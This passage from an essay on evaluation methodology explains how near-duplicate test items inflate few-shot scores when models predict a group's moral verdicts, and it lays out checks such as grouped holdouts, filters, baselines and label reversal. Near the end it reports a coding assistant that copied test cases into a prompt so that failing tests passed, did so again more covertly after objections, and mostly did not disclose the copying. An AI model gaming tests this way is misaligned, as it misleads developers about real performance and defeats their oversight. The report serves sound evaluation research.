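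Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, found effects of similar size on eight tabular datasets. Copying 20% of the test rows into the training data raised AUC by 1.52 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval of 0.40 to 2.80. The rise was 2.55 points for random forests, which combine many decision trees, and 0.65 for logistic regression. The rise reached 4.82 points on a difficult artificial dataset. On several of the other datasets, AUC could not rise much because the models already scored close to 100.

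Fröbe and colleagues measured how near-duplicates affect the scores of text search models. Their main test, Robust04, has 250 search topics, and 69% of them had near-duplicates among more than 10 million web queries that developers use to train such models. They trained five models on sets of 1,000 to 128,000 examples. Each set contained no near-duplicates, a fixed number of near-duplicates, or that same number of examples from the test topics themselves. The scores below measure the quality of the top ten results, from 0 to 1.

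| Model | No leakage | Near-duplicates | Test topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duet | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.224 |
| KNRM | 0.194 | 0.214 | 0.309 |
| monoBERT | 0.394 | 0.373 | 0.396 |
| monoT5 | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.478 |
| PACRR | 0.382 | 0.364 | 0.391 |

Near-duplicates improved only one of the five scores. For monoT5, which the researchers examined in most detail, the benefit on the affected topics shrank as they added unrelated training examples, which made the mix more realistic. But a small effect can still change which model scores higher. Duet scored slightly higher than KNRM without leakage and lower with it.

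Spiesberger and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are the closest of these to language model evaluation. They trained Olmo 3 on versions of half the problems in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. With exact copies of MBPP problems, accuracy rose by 17 points on the half used in training and 2 points on the other half. With paraphrases, it rose by 9 and 7 points, so only about 2 points of the gain depended on having seen a version of the same problem. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Most of these gains evidently came from practice on the benchmark's style of problem, and a grouped split would not remove the effect of that practice from the score.

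### Why these sizes don't transfer to prompting

In most of these experiments, the leaked items were a small part of a large training set. Fröbe and colleagues' largest set had 1,000 leaked examples among 128,000, or 0.8%. A single sibling may matter much more in a prompt with eight demonstrations, because it makes up an eighth of the examples and the model can read it while answering. But only 3% of the probes in the 800-item dataset have a sibling among eight random demonstrations, so the effect on the total score could be smaller than in any of these studies.

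Roth and Sharma always copied test rows with the correct label, so learning the copies could only help on those rows. In a values test, however, a sibling may have the opposite verdict, and copying that verdict would lower the score. Many of the tabular models also had little room to improve, whereas a model that correctly predicts 65% of a group's verdicts could gain much more.

It is also unclear which kind of program a prompted language model most resembles. Nearest-neighbour programs benefited greatly from duplicates in Roth's study, and similarity retrieval puts the nearest neighbours in the model's prompt. But Llama 3 did better than a vote among its retrieved examples in Chen and colleagues' tests, so it doesn't use them as a nearest-neighbour program would. Roth leaves open whether the study's results apply to text.

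The experiments on prompts are a better guide, although their results differ. Adding siblings changed accuracy by between −5 and +4 points in Amini and colleagues' dialogue tests, while about half of the gain in Mishra and colleagues' manifesto test depended on sentences from the same document. These results vary too much for any standard correction to be reliable, so a researcher with a values dataset has to run both row-level and grouped cross-validation to measure the effect.

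## Choosing what to hold out and checking for lookup

A grouped split keeps siblings on the same side, but the researcher still has to decide which kinds of siblings to group. A hospital that wants an assistant to recognize a reworded question needs a different test than a researcher who claims that a model has learned what nurses think about honesty.

### Matching the holdout to the claim

The table shows what to hold out for different claims. The probe in each row is the story in which Amira, the nurse, reports her colleague's overdose error.

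| What is new in the probe | What may stay in the pool | What to leave out | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same story in other words | Word-for-word copies | The model recognizes a case whose verdict it has already seen |
| Scenario | Joel's overdose story and other stories about Amira | Every version of Amira's overdose story | The model can judge new events, though perhaps only by matching them to a story with the same plot |
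| Template | Stories with other plots, such as theft from the ward | Every overdose story, whoever is in it | The model can judge a new kind of situation |
| Character | Stories about other people, including Joel's overdose story | Every story about Amira | The model doesn't need to know how the group has judged Amira before |
| Person whose verdicts the model predicts | Other people's verdicts, even on the same story | All of that person's verdicts | The model can predict a stranger's verdict from other people's |
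| Value domain | Stories about loyalty to friends, for example | Every story about honesty at work | What the model learned about one value helps it with another |

Anyone who claims that a model has learned a group's values should normally hold out the whole template, because a scenario holdout keeps Joel's story in the pool, and a group that approves of Joel's report will very probably approve of Amira's. In a survey test, all the claims about one question should likewise be held out together.

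Leaving out a template also removes every rewording of the probe, but it doesn't remove other stories about the same character. A researcher who wants the template and the character to be new has to hold out both, as in the design that crosses scenarios with characters.

Holding out a person can leave a strong clue in the prompt. If nine nurses judged Amira's report right, the model can predict that the tenth did too without any information about that nurse. Comparing the model's accuracy with that of simply predicting the other nurses' majority verdict would show whether the model does any better.

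A low score on a new value domain is hard to interpret because a group's views on loyalty, for example, may not follow from its views on honesty. In that case, even a perfect understanding of one wouldn't help with the other.

### The case for judging by precedent

The main objection to a strict holdout is that comparing a new case with a similar old one is a reasonable way to apply values, and courts do it openly. A test that removes every similar case could therefore penalize a model for reasoning well and understate its usefulness to people who keep asking similar questions.

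Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose aligning AI systems using rated cases that can serve as precedents for new questions. They start with questions that people might ask an AI system and consult experts about which details affect what a good answer would be. GPT-4 then writes variations that change one of those details, and members of the public rate how appropriate different kinds of answer are.

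In one example, the owner of a mobile game company asks for legal advice. In its three variations, the company's advertisers collect no data about players, collect it separately, or collect it and share it with the company. A repository like this deliberately includes many variations of the same question. A template holdout would remove every version of the game company's question, even though the repository is meant to help with new questions like it.

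There is some evidence that precedents help models match a group's decisions. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had language models decide whether to remove Reddit comments and how toxic social media posts were. One version of the method gave the model written rules. The other retrieved 15 past cases, asked the model which applied, and based the decision on those. Past cases raised accuracy by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points over written rules for four of the five groups whose decisions the models had to match. The gain for the fifth group was not statistically significant.

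In four groups, human judges who used the same method were also more accurate than judges with written rules. But that advantage disappeared when they could look at the past cases and then decide freely. Much of the benefit apparently came from following the recorded decisions, which is close to lookup, except that the judges also had to choose which cases to follow. Chen and Zhang drew the past cases and the test cases at random from the same collections, so near-copies such as repeated spam may have contributed to the gain.

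But precedents don't always help. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy and requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims. When they added three similar past cases, all decided as the policy required, agreement with human judges fell by about 20 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

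Judging by precedent also differs from copying a label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that a later court must either follow a binding precedent or distinguish it by pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a different result. Suppose a court rules that someone who received trust property as a gift must give it back. A later court may let another recipient keep a similar gift because she had already relied on it to take out a loan. A model that only copied the earlier decision would get the second case wrong.

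Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that new questions may have no close precedent in the repository. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that judges rely more on values when a new case differs in important ways from past ones. If that is also true of models, the score without siblings comes closer to measuring how well a model applies a group's values.

The best response to the objection is to report both scores and weight them by how often near-repeats occur in real use. Let r be the share of real questions that have a near-duplicate in the pool. Then

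expected accuracy in use = r × (accuracy with siblings in the pool) + (1 − r) × (accuracy without them)

Suppose a model gets 80% of a set of probes right when their siblings are in the pool and 72% right when the siblings are left out. If 30% of real questions are near-repeats, the expected accuracy is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 72, or about 74%. If 90% are near-repeats, it is about 79%.

The value of r has to be estimated from real questions, because a dataset with four variants of every story has so many near-repeats only because its makers wrote them. A researcher could take a random sample of users' questions, find the closest cases in the pool for each, and have people judge whether any is a near-duplicate. The estimate will need updating, since r rises as the developer adds cases and falls when a new kind of user arrives. The formula also assumes that near-repeats share their siblings' verdict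 about as often in use as in the test.

### An invented evaluation

Five checks help to establish how much of a score depends on lookup. The following invented evaluation shows how to carry them out.

A researcher wants to know whether a model can predict which acts a hospital's nurses would call right or wrong, including in kinds of situations it has not been shown. The researcher uses a row-level split and tests the model on 400 probes, each with eight demonstrations chosen by similarity retrieval. To keep the arithmetic simple, 300 of the prompts contain exactly one sibling of the probe, which is always the demonstration most similar to it, and the other 100 contain none. The nurses gave the sibling and the probe the same verdict in 240 of these 300 prompts and opposite verdicts in 60.

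The model scores 65% without demonstrations and 78% with them, an alignment gain of 13 points. The researcher then reruns the probes, once with each sibling replaced and once with each sibling's label reversed. The table gives the accuracy in all four runs.

| Probes | Number | No demonstrations | Original prompts | Siblings replaced | Siblings' labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling has the same verdict | 240 | 65% | 90% | 75% | 60% |
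| Sibling has the opposite verdict | 60 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| No sibling in the prompt | 100 | 68% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| All | 400 | 65% | 78% | 72% | 64.5% |

### Running the probes through a provenance filter

A provenance filter excludes a probe's siblings from its prompt. Because the claim is about new kinds of situation, the filter here excludes every item that shares the probe's template. The retriever replaces each excluded item with the next most similar allowed item, so every prompt still has eight demonstrations.

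The score falls from 78% to 72%, so the lookup share is 6/13, or 46%, and 7 points of the gain remain. If the score had fallen to 65%, the whole gain would have depended on siblings. If it had stayed at 78%, the siblings might have had no effect, or their good and bad effects might have cancelled out.

Filtering also removes relevant content. The siblings' stories can help even without their labels, so losing them could account for some of the 6 points. For the two models in Amini and colleagues' dialogue tests, filtering lowered accuracy by at most 4 points and sometimes raised it, but the drop could be larger for stories.

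The filter can also miss siblings if the dataset's records don't show that two stories share a template. One story can then stay in the other's prompt, which makes the lookup share too low. Even a perfect filter doesn't stop a model from following the labels of the remaining demonstrations. In one of Yao and colleagues' experiments, a keyword search chose the three past cases from a store. Changing all their labels from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 71 points. The same change still raised it by 25 points after the researchers removed the variants written for the request itself. Whether this remaining influence is a problem depends on the claim, and a researcher who claims only that the model can judge new scenarios may accept it.

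### Copying the nearest label without a language model

The copying baseline answers each probe with the label of its most similar demonstration. It needs no language model and takes seconds to run. In the invented evaluation, it is right on the 240 probes whose sibling has the same verdict and wrong on the 60 whose sibling has the opposite verdict. If it is also right on 55 of the 100 probes without a sibling, it scores 295 out of 400, or 74%, only 4 points below the model.

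The researcher also runs the baseline on the filtered prompts, where it scores 57%. The model scores 72% on those prompts, so it must be doing more than copying the nearest label there. The baseline's 17-point drop shows how much the siblings' labels helped a program that relied on them completely, while the model dropped only 6 points.

A high baseline score doesn't prove that the model copied, because the model might have reached the same answers from the stories themselves, as it did for 65% of the probes with no demonstrations. To find out, the researcher has to change the demonstrations and see whether the answers change.

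A low baseline score does not rule out lookup, because a model may be reversing labels instead of copying them. For example, if two items make opposite claims about one survey question, the model could label one by reversing the label of the other. A second baseline that gives the opposite label would reveal this. The researcher should choose between copying and reversing on separate development items, because picking whichever scores higher on the probes would inflate the baseline.

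The baseline may also use less of the prompt than the model does. When a prompt contains several siblings, a vote among all eight labels could predict the answer better than the nearest label alone. Chen and Zhang plotted such a vote alongside their own method for 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 retrieved cases.

### Reversing the labels of siblings only

For this check, the researcher flips each sibling's label ("right" to "wrong" or "wrong" to "right") and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, so any change in the model's answers must come from the labels.

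The clearest measure is how often the model's answer matches the sibling's true verdict. For the 300 probes with a sibling, the match rate is 84% with the original labels, 68% with the siblings replaced and 54% with the siblings' labels reversed, so reversing the labels changed at least 30% of the answers. If the rate had stayed at 84%, the model would have been using the sibling's story or its own judgement instead of the label.

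Yao and colleagues ran a similar test on seven models, using three past cases that were near-copies of the request. They changed all three labels from "deny" to "approve" and measured how much the approval rate rose. In one example, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six attempts with no past cases, in none of six with the near-copies labelled "deny", and in all six with the same near-copies labelled "approve".

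Across 65 requests, changing the labels raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 points, Claude Haiku 5.5's by 28, GPT-6 Luna's by 23 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 11. The researchers detected no rise for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. In a second set of near-copies, which changed only the detail that made the request a close call, Sol moved 8 points away from the labels. The largest models may therefore copy labels much less than the small ones in earlier experiments. However, the researchers had chosen requests that DeepSeek found difficult, so other models might respond differently to requests that they find difficult.

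A small average change can hide larger changes on individual requests. With the second set of near-copies, Opus's average change was only −4 points, but "approve" labels made it more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20. The researcher should count changed answers as well as compare the totals.

A model that ignores the labels can still respond to the stories. Yao and colleagues removed the labels and compared the effect of past cases that deserved approval with that of past cases that deserved denial. Approval rates for all six Claude and GPT models were 13 to 41 points lower with the deserving cases. In the hot water example, the deserving cases included a flat with no running water, and having only ten minutes of hot water may have seemed minor by comparison. Siblings in a values test could have the same effect. A story about a fatal overdose, whatever its label,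 might make Amira's report of a harmless one seem less important.

Wrong labels can also hurt performance, which makes it hard to measure the text's contribution. When Amini and colleagues put wrong labels on examples from the probe's own meeting, the models did about as well as with the filter. The researchers first concluded that the text of those examples added nothing, but withdrew that conclusion after testing the text without any label. For Qwen, the text had helped about as much as the wrong label had hurt.

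Reversing every label in the prompt would be a different test. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes such experiments, for example swapping "positive" and "negative" throughout, and concludes that small language models can't learn to use labels in reverse. A model that fails to learn the reversed rule might still copy the label of a near-duplicate, while a more capable model might learn the rule and apply it to every probe, including those without a sibling.

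Instructions can't replace these checks. Telling DeepSeek not to rely on recorded decisions reduced the effect of the labels from 39 to 29 points. Warning it that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 22.

### Plotting scores against similarity

If a model depends on near-duplicates, its accuracy should rise as the nearest demonstration becomes more similar to the probe. The researcher computes the cosine similarity between each probe and its nearest demonstration, groups the probes into similarity bands and measures accuracy in each band. The filtered scores below use the same bands, so each row compares the same probes.

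| Similarity in the original prompt | Probes | No demonstrations | Original prompts | Siblings replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 200 | 64% | 83% | 72% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 100 | 64% | 74% | 72% |
| Below 0.7 | 100 | 68% | 72% | 72% |

Accuracy with the original prompts rises from 72% in the lowest similarity band to 83% in the highest. With the siblings replaced, it is 72% in every band, so the siblings account for the rise. If accuracy had still risen with similarity after filtering, the filter might have missed some siblings, or the probes in the highest band might have been easier.

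The scores with siblings replaced are essential because probes with close neighbours may be easier than the rest for reasons unrelated to lookup. The comparison of exposed and unexposed probes has the same problem.

In this example, every probe with a similarity above 0.7 has a sibling and every probe below 0.7 has none, so the plot can't show whether an equally similar story from another template would have helped as much. Amini and colleagues had the same problem with their recorded meetings. They compared examples from the probe's own meeting with examples from other meetings that had the same label. The two examples differed in similarity by more than 0.1 for all 598 probes they examined, so they couldn't separate the effect of coming from the same meeting from that of being more similar.

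The result also depends on the encoder, which may give a thorough paraphrase a lower similarity score than an unrelated story that shares its stock phrases. A flat line is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use siblings.

### Scoring matching and opposite siblings separately

The siblings raise accuracy from 75% to 90% on probes with the same verdict and lower it from 60% to 40% on probes with the opposite verdict. Probes with a same-verdict sibling make up 60% of the test, and those with an opposite-verdict sibling make up 15%. The overall effect is 0.6 × 15 − 0.15 × 20 = 6 points, the same as the effect found with the filter.

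With a different mix, the filter alone could have missed the problem. If 150 siblings had carried the same verdict and 150 the opposite one, the overall effect would have been 0.375 × 15 − 0.375 × 20, a loss of about 2 points. The model would have copied just as often, but removing the siblings would have raised its score slightly.

This check also helps answer the objection about precedent. A model that used precedents well would follow the sibling when the cases were alike and distinguish it when a changed detail mattered, so it would gain on matching siblings without losing on opposite ones. The invented model loses 20 points on the opposite ones, so it isn't distinguishing them reliably.

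Only a comparison of the scores from the original prompts with those from the filtered run can show what the siblings changed. Amini and colleagues point out that in dialogue, a model that copies nothing may still do well when a label repeats and badly when it changes. The same could happen in a values test if opposite siblings mostly come from stories with unusual verdicts. For example, the nurses might disapprove of a broken promise in every version of a story except one, where the promise was to keep a dangerous secret. A model may misjudge that version whether or not its siblings are in the prompt.

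There may also be few opposite siblings. With 60 unrelated probes and an accuracy of 40%, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points, and it is wider if several probes come from the same scenario. A researcher who expects few opposite siblings could write more before the test by changing the detail most likely to reverse a verdict, then collecting the group's verdicts on the new versions.

From these results, the researcher could claim a 7-point gain on new kinds of situation. The 80% and 72% in the earlier calculation are the model's scores on the 300 probes with a sibling, before and after filtering. If 30% of the nurses' real questions are near-repeats, the hospital should expect the model to be right about 74% of the time.

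### Recording where demonstrations come from

All of these checks require the researcher to know which demonstrations are siblings of which probes. This is harder to know when an AI system helps write the prompt.

In 2026, a developer working to improve a small text classifier noticed that it kept failing the same test cases. The developer asked a coding assistant to add some unusual examples to the prompt, and many of the failing cases then passed because the assistant had copied them into the prompt. When the developer objected, the assistant copied test cases again in a less obvious way, and it wrote new examples only after several more complaints. The copying was not visible in the test score.

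The developer then turned the incident into a small experiment with a spam classifier. In 20 runs per model, the developer gave four models the classifier's prompt and test set and asked for about ten more varied examples. Qwen3-coder copied test cases in 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Gemini disclosed the copying in two of its 11 runs and Qwen in none. When told to replace the copies, Qwen still used test cases in four of its 15 runs and Gemini in one of its 11.

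Twenty runs of one task can't establish how common this is, and none of the four models is among the newest. But Claude Sonnet 5's results are relevant to values tests even though it copied no test case. Some of its examples closely followed the test cases' templates, and a search for exact copies would have missed these near-duplicates in the prompt.

A log of each demonstration's origin would make such cases easier to catch. It should record the source item, the person or program that wrote the demonstration, and whether that writer could see the test set at the time. A researcher who uses a coding assistant should keep the final probes where the assistant can't access them, and compare every new demonstration with the probes before running the test. If an assistant has already seen the probes, it is safest to write new ones.

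### What to report

Readers can't judge a result if the researcher leaves these details out. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It recommends publishing a checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for each skipped item. For a few-shot test of values, a short version would include:

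1. The claim, the level of holdout that matches it, and what stayed in the pool.
2. The source of the demonstrations, the method for finding siblings, and the share of probes with a sibling in the pool and in the prompt.
3. The zero-shot, original and filtered scores on the same probes, with intervals that treat siblings as a group.
4. The copying baseline's score with the original and filtered prompts.
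5. Separate scores for probes with matching and opposite siblings, with the number of each.
6. The number of answers that changed when the siblings' labels were reversed.
7. Scores by similarity to the nearest demonstration, before and after filtering.
8. For any claim about usefulness, the estimated share of near-repeats in real use and the weighted score.
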